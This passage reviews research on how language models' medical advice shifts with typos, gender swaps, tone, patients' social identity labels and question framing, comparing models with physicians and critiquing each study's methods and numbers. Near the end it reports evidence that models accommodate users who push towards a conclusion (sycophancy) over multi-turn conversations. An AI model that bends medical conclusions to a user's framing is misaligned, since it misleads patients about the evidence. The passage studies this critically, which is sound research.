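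The conversations and summaries also changed people's recommendations more than models'. Given a summary, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often than with the original vignette, and recommended resources about 20% less often. The models' overall recommendations barely changed. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the generated text may have hidden or played down clinical details, and their example fits that explanation. The original vignette describes a 45-year-old man with an itchy facial rash and gives a doctor's examination findings. The summary omits his age and sex, leaves out most of the examination and adds that he has no known allergies. With that much information missing, a change in advice can't be attributed to format alone.

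### Ten physicians and five models

The second study, *Sense and Sensitivity*, is larger and uses qualified doctors. Its 1,954 cases come from Reddit, OncQA, medical exams and a set of short scenarios for testing clinical judgement. GPT-4o made the gender and tone edits, bringing the total to 6,232 versions, including the originals. The tone edits cover only the Reddit posts and OncQA's cancer cases, because the other texts are not in a patient's own words. They are also milder than Llama-3-8B's. The instructions allowed at most one or two intensifiers per sentence. For example, "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze".

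Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience, half of them in family medicine, gave 7,356 sets of answers. They read 2,454 of the scenarios, with three doctors reading each one and no doctor seeing two versions of the same case. Five models, none of them current, gave 226,191 responses to the same three questions. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used the majority answer. For both doctors and models, the correct answer is the one chosen by a majority of the three physicians who read the unedited version.

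| | Accuracy on unedited cases (%) | Points lost after gender edits | Points lost after colourful edit | Change where the doctors' verdict held (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 90.5 | 2.2 | 5 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7 | 3.4 | 10 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9 | 10.4 | 16 | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7 | 2.2 | 5 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1 | 15.0 | 13 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2 | 3.3 | under 4 | −1.3 |

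GPT-4o slightly outscored the doctors on unedited cases, but its score fell by 10.11 points after the colourful edit, about twice the doctors' drop. Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.91 points. Llama-3.3-70B lost about as much as the doctors after the colourful and gender edits, but more when the tone was uncertain. The claim that models are more sensitive than doctors is therefore true of GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek, and doubtful for the other two models.

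MedGemma-27B, which Google tuned for medicine, was the least accurate model and lost at most 3.62 points. This steadiness has little value because always giving the more common answer to each question would be right for about 84% to 86% of patients, which is more accurate than either MedGemma or DeepSeek before any edit. Some of MedGemma's changed answers will also have corrected mistakes.

DeepSeek-R1-32B, the only reasoning model of the five, lost more accuracy than any other after gender edits. This suggests that reasoning models may not be solving the problem, although this one is far smaller than the commercial ones. Oddly, on the question about visits, swapping the patient's gender lowered its accuracy about as much as rewriting the tone of the whole message. Accuracy fell from 82.8% to 59.6% when GPT-4o swapped the gender, 59.5% when it removed the gender, 61.8% with colourful language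 and 59.0% with uncertain language.

GPT-4o produced all the edited versions, but the baseline texts never went through it. If GPT-4o made small unrequested changes, or if the two sets of texts differed in layout, that could lower the scores after every edit. A paraphrase control like the one Yang and colleagues used for gender swaps would help show how much of the loss is due to gender or tone.

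### Whether the doctors changed their minds

The physicians' majority verdict changed most often on whether the patient should manage at home, in 154 of 669 cases (23%) after the gender swap and 59 of 223 (26%) after the colourful edit. But different doctors read the two versions, so some of these changes are just differences of opinion between two panels. No second panel read the unedited cases, so the number of such changes is unknown.

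The published figures leave open whether the doctors' verdicts changed because of the edits or by chance. The doctors' accuracy on managing at home was 85.4%, which, with three votes per case, means one doctor disagreed with the other two on 44% of cases. If doctors judge independently, two panels would then reach different verdicts on identical text in 15% to 29% of cases, enough to account for all the changes. But the study also reports 91% agreement among doctors on this question. At that level, chance would produce different verdicts in at most 9% of cases, and most of the changes would be due to the edits.

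The two figures cannot both be right, and the explanation may lie in how the researchers scored the doctors. As they describe it, the correct answer to an unedited case is the majority answer of the same doctors being scored. If two doctors say "visit" and a third says "no visit", the correct answer is "visit" and the panel scores two out of three. The doctors therefore score at least 67% on every unedited case, however hard it is. The models' answers don't count towards the majority, so the test is harder for them.

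A fourth doctor, like the models, would be scored against a majority formed by other people. If the four doctors would split two against two on a case, the fourth always disagrees with the majority of the other three and scores zero, where the panel of three scored two-thirds. On every other case, the fourth doctor's expected score is the same as the panel's. The researchers scored the doctors who read the edited versions this way, so these doctors' accuracy would fall somewhat even if the edits had no effect. Two-two splits on about 3.5% of the cases would be enough to account for the whole 2.2-point loss after gender edits.

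The doctors' own votes raise their score on unedited cases, so GPT-4o's true lead is probably larger than 1.2 points. The votes also exaggerate the doctors' losses after edits, so the doctors are probably less affected by the edits than they appear in the table.

The size of these effects is unclear because the reported numbers don't fit the described method. The doctors scored 85.4% on managing at home overall, and 92.1% on the 515 cases where the verdict stayed the same after the gender swap. They must therefore have scored about 63% on the other 154, but taking the majority of three votes as the correct answer guarantees a score of at least 67%. Either the correct answers or the scores came from some other procedure.

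### Stated gender and the doctors' accuracy

To separate the effect of a patient's stated gender from that of the complaint, the researchers also compared accuracy for patients who were originally women and patients who were originally men, before and after the genders were swapped. A gap caused by stated gender should reverse after the swap, while a gap caused by differences in the patients' complaints should remain.

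Stated gender made almost no difference to the doctors' accuracy on the resource and visit questions. On resources, they were 2.5 points less accurate for the original women than for the original men before the swap, and 2.2 points less accurate after it. On visits, the gap was 0.1 points before the swap and 0.2 after.

Of the models, MedGemma had the clearest gap against women. On visits, it was 8.5 points less accurate for women than for men at baseline, and still 5.5 points less accurate for the same patients once the text described them as men. If the two effects add, the complaints account for about 7 points of the 8.5-point gap and stated gender for about 1.5. A study that compared only the unedited cases of women and men would have attributed all 8.5 points to gender. The typo experiment's comparison of women with men has this weakness.

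In both studies, doctors read a paragraph on a screen and chose yes or no. A doctor in a clinic also sees the patient's face, hears their voice and may have a full waiting room. Neither study recorded diagnoses, so a doctor could correctly send two patients with chest pain for a visit but attribute one's pain to anxiety and the other's to heart disease, and the results would not show the difference.

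### Cases where the doctors' verdict held

The last column of the accuracy table leaves out cases where the physicians' majority verdict changed, since those edits may have altered the medical content. On the remaining cases, averaged over the four edits, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and DeepSeek's by 14.2, while the doctors' rose by 0.8.

The doctors' figure does not measure how steady doctors are, because the researchers kept only cases where at least two of three doctors gave the correct answer both before and after the edit. The doctors' average can therefore change only if the number of cases with one dissenting doctor changes. If the researchers had instead kept only the cases where GPT-4o gave the same answer before and after the edit, GPT-4o's change would have been exactly zero.

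For the models the analysis is more useful. GPT-4o's loss after the colourful edit drops from about 10 points to 5.4, so around half of it came from cases where the doctors' verdict had changed too. Qwen's loss hardly drops, from 15.9 to 14.8. DeepSeek's largest losses were on visits and resources. (The paper's summary gives its loss on visits as 12.5 points, but the detailed tables average 22.5, and the overall figure of 14.2 is correct only with 22.5.)

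*Sense and Sensitivity* describes these remaining losses as a conservative lower bound on sensitivity to surface features. This slightly overstates the result, because a yes-or-no verdict can stay the same while the case changes. For example, a hedge could make three doctors less sure that a patient needs a visit without changing anyone's answer. *Sense and Sensitivity* acknowledges in its limitations section that an unchanged verdict does not prove two versions equivalent.

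But two of its examples are hard to explain as changes of meaning. A cancer patient writes that she has had difficulty and pain when swallowing for a week. In the uncertain version, she has "some difficulty swallowing" and asks whether this is "likely" a side effect of her treatment. The physicians recommended a visit and a test or referral for both versions, but four of the five models, including GPT-4o, dropped both recommendations after the edit. The same kind of edit had the opposite effect in the other example, where a patient has stomach pain after a spicy lunch. The physicians saw no need for tests, and none of the models recommended any for the original message, but all five did after GPT-4o added a few hedges.

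### Too much care and too little

The study measures two kinds of error. The harm rate is how often a model failed to recommend care that a patient needed. The overburden rate is how often it recommended a visit, test or referral that the physicians judged unnecessary. (In one place the paper defines harm to include care "inappropriately recommended", which would make the two rates overlap, but its chart treats harm as missed care.) The researchers found that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and often did so even more after the cases were edited.

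The paper plots both rates without printing them, but its tables allow an estimate. Let s be the share of patients needing a visit whom a model sends for one, and t the share of the remaining patients whom it does not send. Always giving the more common answer would be right for about 85% of patients, and I take that answer to be "visit", which fits the finding that models over-recommend. Then:

accuracy = 0.85s + 0.15t

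balanced accuracy = (s + t) / 2

The paper gives both quantities, so we can solve for s and t. GPT-4o's accuracy on visits was 0.964 and its balanced accuracy was 0.953, which gives s = 0.97 and t = 0.94. It therefore failed to recommend a visit to about 3% of the patients who needed one, and recommended one to about 6% of those who didn't. The table shows the same calculation for the other models and the doctors.

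| | Needed visits missed: baseline | Needed visits missed: gender swapped | Unneeded visits advised: baseline | Unneeded visits advised: gender swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 5% | 6% | 10% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 7% | 6% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6% | 19% | 13% | 31% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2% | 2% | 61% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 16% | 38% | 22% | 54% |
| MedGemma-27B | 29% | 29% | 35% | 38% |

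Before any edit, every model except GPT-4o advised more unneeded visits than the doctors did. Llama advised a visit for about three in five of the patients who could have stayed at home. Its accuracy was still 89.5%, because these patients are only about 15% of the total. The doctors' own votes improve their baseline figures, which probably explains part of the rise from 10% to 20%.

Llama erred mostly by recommending needless visits, which is safer because a missed visit can do far more harm. DeepSeek made many errors of both kinds.

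### Reduced care in 2025, unnecessary care in 2026

The team's two main results seem to contradict each other. In the typo experiment, Gourabathina and colleagues warned that edits reduce the care models recommend. A year later, they warned that models recommend too much care, especially after edits.

The findings conflict partly because they rest on different measures. The 2025 study counted cases where a model recommended care for the original message but not for the reworded one, while over-recommendation means advising more care than physicians did. A model can over-recommend care and still withdraw some recommendations when messages are reworded, and one that sends nearly everyone to a clinic has the most recommendations it could withdraw.

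Of every 100 patients in the 2026 study, about 85 needed a visit and 15 did not. Averaged over the five models, swapping the gender added roughly 7 missed visits and 3 unneeded ones. The rate of unneeded visits rose more steeply because it is calculated over only 15 patients, but the net effect was about 4 fewer visits per 100 patients, close to the net loss in the 2025 data. The same calculation for managing at home gives almost no net change, which also matches 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen account for most of the lost visits, while Llama moved slightly towards more care. The two studies may agree partly by luck, since the 2025 figure covers nine edits and the 2026 figure covers only the gender swap.

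How the researchers asked for advice probably matters too. In both later studies the models answered yes or no directly, instead of writing replies for Llama-3-8B to label. The student study used almost the same models as the typo experiment, in the same year, and they hardly ever recommended managing at home, so newer models cannot fully explain the excess of care in 2026. A direct question may push a model towards the cautious answer, whereas a written reply can include both kinds of advice.

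In a side test at temperature 0, Gourabathina and colleagues asked the three questions together instead of one at a time, and 11% to 21% of the answers changed, depending on the model and the question. These changes are larger than most of the effects the team attributes to typos or tone, although the team did not subtract run-to-run variation in the side test. The paper nonetheless describes the results as largely similar. The researchers also asked the questions together in 2026.

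The remaining differences are harder to assess. Llama-3-8B wrote the tone and gender edits in 2025, and GPT-4o wrote lighter ones in 2026. Clinicians judged cases from only about 137 patients in 2025, compared with 671 in 2026. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

Results also differ across other tests of triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test of triage*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found that OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, tended towards caution. They contrast it with an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little urgency for 51.6% of true emergencies. In *LLMs near physician diagnosis but lag in triage*, a test on 48 short cases, more structured prompts improved the models' accuracy and made their advice more cautious.

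## Social identity stated in the case

Medical notes often mention a patient's race, housing, income or sexual orientation. Researchers test whether such facts alter a model's advice by adding a label such as "unhoused" to a case and leaving the symptoms and test results unchanged. In the largest experiment of this kind, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues found that several labels changed the care models recommended. The size of these effects varies across later studies, and two found no significant effects. The results are also harder to judge than those for typos, because a doctor may have good reason to treat an unhoused patient differently.

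### One thousand emergency cases, 32 backgrounds

Omar's team at Mount Sinai, a New York medical school, gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds. The team collected more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage priority, tests, treatment and mental health assessment, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the school's announcement of the study.

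Models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, queer, intersex, asexual and other identities). They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) reports that these patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

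Tzortzatou Nanopoulou reports that some LGBTQIA+ groups were recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times more often "than other groups". This multiple is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a rise from 1% to 6% and a rise from 15% to 90% are both sixfold. It also depends on the comparison, and *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco, compares the models' advice with what doctors would recommend. Suppose doctors would recommend an assessment for 5% of patients, while a model recommends one for 25% of unlabelled patients and 30% of gay patients. The gay patients would then get the advice six times as often as doctors would give it, but only 1.2 times as often as unlabelled patients. Most of the excess would be general over-recommendation, which the MIT team also found in its 2026 study.

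In their summaries, Mount Sinai says the labels changed the models' decisions "occasionally", while UCSF says "often". Statistical significance can't show which is more accurate. Each background accounts for about 53,000 recommendations, so even a difference of one percentage point is significant.

### Bowel complaints

Three of the same researchers also worked on a smaller study with clearer numbers, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025). A language model wrote 100 clinic cases, and two senior gastroenterologists reviewed them. Ten models then answered four questions about each case: whether the bowel disease was functional (without visible damage, as in irritable bowel syndrome), and whether the patient needed further tests, an endoscopy or a mental health referral. Each case came in 34 versions, one without any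 label and 33 with.

The clearest differences were in mental health referrals. Compared with the unlabelled version, the odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 1.99), 1.50 times for Black transgender women, 1.49 times for low-income patients and 1.48 times for unemployed patients. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1.63 would raise a referral rate of 20% to 29%, and a rate of 50% to 62%. The rate always rises by a smaller factor than the odds, so these increases are all far less than sixfold.

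The study's 136,000 responses amount to one answer per model, question and version, so they can't show how much answers vary between runs. Random variation would largely cancel out over 1,000 pairs of answers, though, so it is unlikely to explain a consistent rise. The reference group is a bigger problem, because a case labeled "unemployed" differs from an unlabeled one both in what it reveals about the patient and in mentioning social circumstances at all. The odds ratios for poor, unemployed, unhoused and transgender patients are also close together, so the models may be responding to a general sign of hardship.

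### Triage by race and sex

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, took the records of 190 real emergency patients from a public hospital dataset. They wrote twelve versions of each record, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial categories, which made 2,280 in total. Seven models then assigned each version a level on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (needs immediate life-saving care) to 5 (not urgent). The table gives the groups with the most and least urgent average level. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the number of patients that the published averages imply.

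| Model | Most urgent | Least urgent | Gap in levels | Patients implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Native Hawaiian women (2.38) | White men (3.05) | 0.66 | 65 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Native Hawaiian women (2.17) | American Indian men (2.80) | 0.63 | 60 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Black women (2.52) | Asian and White men (3.10) | 0.57 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | Hispanic men (2.89) | American Indian men and women (3.18) | 0.30 | 44 |
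| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Hispanic men (2.81) | Black men (2.89) | 0.08 | 190 |
| o3-mini | Native Hawaiian women (2.84) | Native Hawaiian men (2.91) | 0.07 | 190 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | American Indian and Native Hawaiian men (2.46) | White men (2.52) | 0.06 | 190 |

The averages for the first four models seem to leave out most of the 190 patients, perhaps because some answers were unusable. Levels are whole numbers, so an average over all 190 patients would be a multiple of 1/190. The averages for these models are not, but they fit the smaller patient counts in the table. All the large gaps are in these four models. Each comparison is still within the same patients, but the patients who remain may not be typical.

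In Lee and colleagues' table, White men are the least preferred group in two models and tie for last with Asian men in a third, although the paper describes them as the least preferred in all the models. Race had a significant effect in five models, though the whole gap in Llama equals moving 11 of 190 patients by one level. Sex had a significant effect in three models, all of which rated women as more urgent than men. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in triage, cites a French study of over 150,000 admissions that found the opposite, with identical patients getting a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when presented as women.

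Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step reduced its gap between White men and Native Hawaiian women from 0.66 to about 0.2. The reasoning model o3-mini showed no significant differences. However, reasoning does not always prevent identity from affecting results, since DeepSeek-R1-32B still performed worse after gender edits.

### Personas and drug side effects

Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025) found the widest gaps, in *Robust or Suggestible?*, but the prompt probably produced much of the effect. They took 1,000 reports of side effects in cancer patients from a US Food and Drug Administration database and asked two models whether the side effect would happen. Each patient appeared with 25 personas, such as "a homeowner" or "a postgraduate degree holder". In the role of a general practitioner, GPT-4o was right 76.3% of the time for people experiencing homelessness and 51.8% for homeowners. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B,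 a small medical model, scored 73.7% for people without a high school education and 45.9% for those with a postgraduate degree.

Every patient in the dataset had the reported side effect, so the correct answer was always "yes", and accuracy is the share of cases in which the model predicted harm. The higher scores for disadvantaged patients therefore mean that the models predicted side effects more often for people who were homeless or had less schooling, not that they served these patients better.

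The prompt stated that the answer without a persona was "Yes" and instructed the models to incorporate the persona and re-evaluate. A model that ignored the persona would have scored 100%. Both models changed many answers for every persona, including homeowners, partly because the prompt instructed them to re-evaluate. The differences between personas and the models' explanations are more informative. GPT-4o wrote that homeowners' stable surroundings reduce the risk of an accidental overdose, and one explanation included the claim that high school graduates are more likely to lose their hair from chemotherapy.

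*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models on tasks including diagnosis and treatment, and found fewer biases linked to education than to sex, ethnicity, income or insurance.

### Tests with no significant effect

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which found that the tool missed half of all emergencies, also varied the patient's race, sex and obstacles to care, such as missing insurance or transport, in 60 vignettes. None had a significant effect. The tool recommended too little urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 8 percentage points fewer such errors for Black patients to 14 more. In one emergency, a complication of diabetes, it recommended too little urgency in four of the eight versions with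 a Black patient and one of the eight with a White patient when the case included laboratory results. With so few answers, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, report a stronger null result. They chose pain because American doctors undertreat it in minority patients. They gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, cases that varied the patient's race (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and sex. Some versions stated the patient's identity, and others implied it with a name such as Lakisha Washington. None of 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 differences in the pain rating were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

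The results for opioids are less precise, and the first of the two experiments could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Both experiments also used a single prompt with a fixed answer format, so the results might differ in a free conversation. The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. The same White male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one model configuration and 93% from another.

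These null results contrast with the older literature. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou cites a systematic review in which 22 of 24 studies found demographic bias. Young and Matthews suggest that the evidence varies with model generation, with clear differences in pain treatment for GPT-2 and GPT-3 but not for GPT-4 or Gemini. The studies also used different tasks, and no one has tested the newest models on Omar's 1,000 cases.

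Where differences appear, minority patients are often recommended more care, whereas in human medicine they tend to be undertreated. The models Omar tested recommended urgent care more often for Black patients, and the few differences that Young and Matthews found within individual models favoured Black patients. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of safety training. The extra care is not always better, since it may be an unnecessary procedure. Income follows the pattern familiar from human medicine, with richer patients recommended more scans.

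### Identity in the way a person writes

A prompt can also reveal a patient's identity without stating it. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used 8,011 real conversations between language models and 1,396 people who supplied their demographic details. They placed each conversation before a medical question, such as whether to see a doctor about a two-day headache. The question was worded the same for every user, so only the earlier conversation could reveal who was asking. They read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly, which avoids the randomness of sampling an answer.

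Llama 3's answers differed significantly between Black and White users on just under half of the 102 medical questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Both Llama 3 and Qwen3 tended to recommend medical attention more to non-White users, except those of mixed ethnicity, than to White users. Both also tended to recommend it less to older users, which is the most worrying result because age is usually a reason for more caution.

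The shifts are small. In the study's chart for ethnicity and gender, the average effects are within roughly 0.1 of zero on the log-odds scale, and a shift of 0.1 moves a 50% chance of "see a doctor" to 52.5%. Kearney and colleagues also chose, for each symptom, the duration and phrasing that left the model most uncertain, so the conversation would probably matter less on clearer questions.

Despite the title, the cause may be something other than the way people talk. The conversations differed in subject as well as style, many were about values or controversial topics, and some users may have stated their identity outright. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so a difference between Black and White users could reflect region. Changing only the dialect tests its effect more directly. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*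 (2026) used a model to translate health questions literally into African American Vernacular English, so that "I have had tremors for a week" became "I been having tremors for a week". As its title indicates, the apparent bias depends on the cue, so a study that signals race by dialect can reach a different conclusion about the same model than one that signals it by name.

The voice in which a case is told can also make a model less accurate. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in three voices: a clinician's, a socioeconomic one that dwelt on money and work, and a cultural one that dwelt on family and tradition. Twelve open models averaged 63.5% accuracy on the clinical retellings, 54.6% on the socioeconomic ones and 53.1% on the cultural ones. In one case, the clinical version reads "no hallucinations", while in the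 cultural version the patient says he does not see "phantoms or spirits that are not there". Most models diagnosed Pick's disease from the clinical version and Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations, from the cultural one.

Three physicians who checked 100 of the questions found no missing or altered facts. But the socioeconomic and cultural retellings are more than twice as long as the clinical ones, often leave out the exact age and usually add some relevant detail. The gap was still 6.5 points among retellings that gave an explicit age and added little detail. The model that wrote the retellings also ran at a higher temperature for those two voices, so Singh and colleagues do not attribute the gap to voice alone.

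### When a label should change the advice

Whether any of these differences is an error depends on whether the label is useful to a doctor. Someone recovering from a leg infection at home needs a clean place to rest, somewhere to keep medicine and a way to come back if a fever develops, so a doctor might keep an unhoused patient in hospital but discharge a homeowner with the same infection. Extra urgency for unhoused patients could therefore be good practice, but a high income doesn't seem to make a scan more useful. A doctor can discuss cheaper options if cost is a concern, but should still mention the scan.

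Mental health referrals are harder to assess. Mental illness is more common among homeless and poor people, so a large gap in referrals doesn't prove prejudice. Even a modest difference in how common a condition is can justify a large difference in advice. Suppose 4% of patients in general and 8% of unhoused patients have undetected depression, and a doctor refers anyone whose risk exceeds 6%. She will refer every unhoused patient and no one else.

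But a base rate matters less once the case contains facts about the individual. If a screening questionnaire cuts the odds of depression tenfold, the two risks in the example fall to about 0.4% and 0.9%, and the doctor should refer neither patient. Base rates can't justify a model that still refers the unhoused patient. Recorded base rates can also be wrong. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou describes an algorithm that estimated patients' needs from past healthcare costs and underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system had spent less on them.

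Ignoring identity would also be a mistake. A transgender man with abdominal pain may be pregnant, and a model that treats him like any other man could miss the pregnancy. According to *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, earlier tests of anti-LGBTQIA+ bias mostly used scenarios unrelated to LGBTQIA+ health. Such tests can show whether a model uses identity without a reason, but they can't show whether it overlooks identity when it matters.

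The studies take different approaches to deciding which differences are unjustified:

| Study | Compared with | Why a difference counts as unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | A reference group and doctors' advice | Neither doctors' advice nor guidelines support it |
| Levartovsky and colleagues | The same case without a label | The clinical facts are the same |
| Lee and colleagues | The other sex and other races | Triage guidelines contain no demographic rules |
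| Liu and colleagues | Other personas | The researchers assume that personas are irrelevant |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Other versions of the same vignette | Physicians set the correct level from guidelines |
| Kearney and colleagues | White, male or young users | A doctor checked that identity should not matter |

Guidelines are the easiest standard to apply, but the lack of a rule about a patient's identity is weak evidence that it shouldn't affect the advice. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that sex may justify a different triage decision even though the guidelines have no rule for it. Physicians can judge whether a label such as homelessness should change the advice, but only if they read the case with the label included. The MIT team's physicians did read the gender-edited cases, and a similar panel for race, housing and income would be valuable. Physicians are not a neutral standard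 either. Young and Matthews cite a study in which half of the White medical students and residents believed false claims about how Black and White bodies differ. Those who believed them judged a Black patient's pain to be milder.

Adding any label can change an answer, a separate problem that matched controls address. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a demographic prefix changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers, but that figure includes the effect of adding any text. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) pairs each label with a counterpart. In one set of results, "White" changed 4.83% of triage levels and "Non-Hispanic Black" changed 4.26%, so a study with only the second label could have mistaken a general effect for a racial one. In another set, labels for stable housing and for homelessness each changed about 18% of the levels, but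 mostly in opposite directions, which shows that the models were responding to what those labels meant.

A control of this kind shows that housing affected the triage level, but not whether it should have. To judge that, researchers can compare the changed priority with what later happened to the patient. Young and Matthews describe a triage audit that did this and found harmful changes in priority when a case mentioned homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance.

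## Leading questions, plain language and health literacy

Depending on what they have heard about a drug, one patient might ask whether it is safe and another whether it is dangerous, though the evidence is the same for both. Researchers use "framing" to mean wording that leans towards one answer. Yun and colleagues, cited earlier on run-to-run variation, designed their experiment to measure the effect of framing. They gave the models the medical evidence along with each question, so the answers did not have to depend on what the models had learned in training.

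### Opposite questions about the same trials

The questions come from 368 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of clinical trials. A small model extracted the treatment and the condition from each review, and the researchers inserted them into 16 pairs of templates. Twelve pairs are single questions and four are steps in a conversation. This produced 5,888 pairs, and 726 more in plain language bring the total to 6,614. In these examples, X is the treatment and Y the condition:

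| Topic | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | How effective is X for Y? | How ineffective is X for Y? |
| Safety | Is X safe for Y? | Is X dangerous for Y? |
| Second opinion | The patient's doctor expects X to work for Y, and the patient asks for the model's view | The doctor expects X to fail, and the patient asks the same |

Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered both versions of each question in about 150 words. Both versions came with the same summaries of the trials in the review, about five on average.

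A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each answer's conclusion "higher", "lower", "same" or "uncertain". For example, some doctors prescribe amantadine for fatigue in multiple sclerosis, and the judge might label an answer "higher" if the answer implied that more patients improved on the drug than on a placebo. Two answers counted as agreeing if they got the same label.

Two reasonable answers about amantadine can also get different labels. Cochrane's reviewers found five poor-quality trials, with 272 patients in total, that reported small and inconsistent improvements. An answer that stressed the improvements would probably be labelled "higher", and one that stressed the poor quality would probably be labelled "uncertain". These two answers would not contradict each other, although Yun and colleagues describe mismatched pairs as contradictory.

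The researchers did not systematically check the judge's labels against human judgement. The judge was right 66.7% of the time on a harder task, in which it had to draw its own conclusion from several trial summaries. Any random errors in its labels would make the run-to-run variation look larger than it was and the effect of framing look smaller.

### What a gap of four points means

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which both answers reached the same conclusion, averaged over the models. The last two rows cover only the comparison of technical with plain language.

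| Questions | Positive wording twice | Positive and negative wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical questions | 76.2 | 72.0 | 4.2 |
| Single questions | 75.4 | 72.4 | 3.0 |
| Conversations | 78.4 | 70.7 | 7.7 |
| Technical terms | 76.1 | 71.5 | 4.6 |
| Plain terms | 75.5 | 71.9 | 3.6 |

Run-to-run variation accounts for about 85% of the disagreement between opposite wordings. The remaining 4.2 points are unlikely to be due to chance, because agreement fell in all eight models and for every type of question.

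How much framing changed the answers is harder to tell. With four possible labels, the earlier formula for yes-or-no decisions becomes

D(pos, neg) = ½[D(pos, pos) + D(neg, neg)] + ½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

D is the chance that two answers get different labels, and pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of label k under the positive and negative wording. The last term measures the shift that framing causes. Yun and colleagues measured D(pos, neg) and D(pos, pos), but they never sent the negative question twice. If answers to the negative question vary as much as answers to the positive one, the last term is 4.2 points. That could mean framing reversed the conclusion outright for about 4 questions in 100, or moved 20 percentage points of probability from one label to another for every question. If two answers to the negative question disagree 28% of the time, the last term is only 2.1 points.

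Some of the gap may also arise because the paired questions differ in content. In one pair, the first question is whether studies show that a treatment is good for a condition, and the second is whether they show that it is harmful, so correct answers would cover different results from the same trials. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the largest effect was for "How effective" against "How ineffective", which are about the same quantity.

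The published figures also give only the rate at which conclusions agreed, so they do not show whether a negative question led to a more negative conclusion. Yun and colleagues suggest that the models were accommodating the user, a tendency known as sycophancy, and the conversations offer some support for this.

### When the user keeps pushing

In the conversations, the simulated user first asks how effective or ineffective a treatment is. The user then mentions a friend's experience and online testimonials, asks the model to confirm that the treatment is safe or dangerous, thanks it and announces a decision. The gap between identical and opposite wordings was 7.7 points in these conversations, compared with 3.0 for single questions.

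The gap was larger for conversations because answers agreed slightly less often in opposite conversations than for opposite single questions, and more often in identical conversations than for identical single questions. We would expect both differences if the models were following the direction in which users pushed. If chance differences had accumulated instead, the identical conversations would have diverged too. However, the single questions cover other topics, so part of the contrast may come from the choice of questions.

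The gap generally widened with each message, though GPT-5.1 and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 8B appeared to be exceptions. The final message is an odd test because the user credits the model with advice it may not have given. In the positive version, the user says they will proceed with the treatment "as you recommended", even if the model advised against it. A good reply would correct this, but a model might instead give a polite acknowledgement that says little about the evidence, which the judge would still have to label.

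### Whether supplied documents steady the answers

Developers often give a chatbot relevant documents so that it relies less on memory. Here the models received trial summaries, but their answers still depended on the wording, and almost a quarter of the pairs disagreed even when the question and the documents were identical. The summaries may still have helped, but the experiment can't show whether they did because every model received them for every question. Running the same pairs with and without the summaries would show the difference.

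Framing barely changed which trials the models cited. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in citations was at most 0.04 lower for opposite wordings than for identical ones. The models seem to have drawn different conclusions from mostly the same trials, and supplying more documents might not prevent that.

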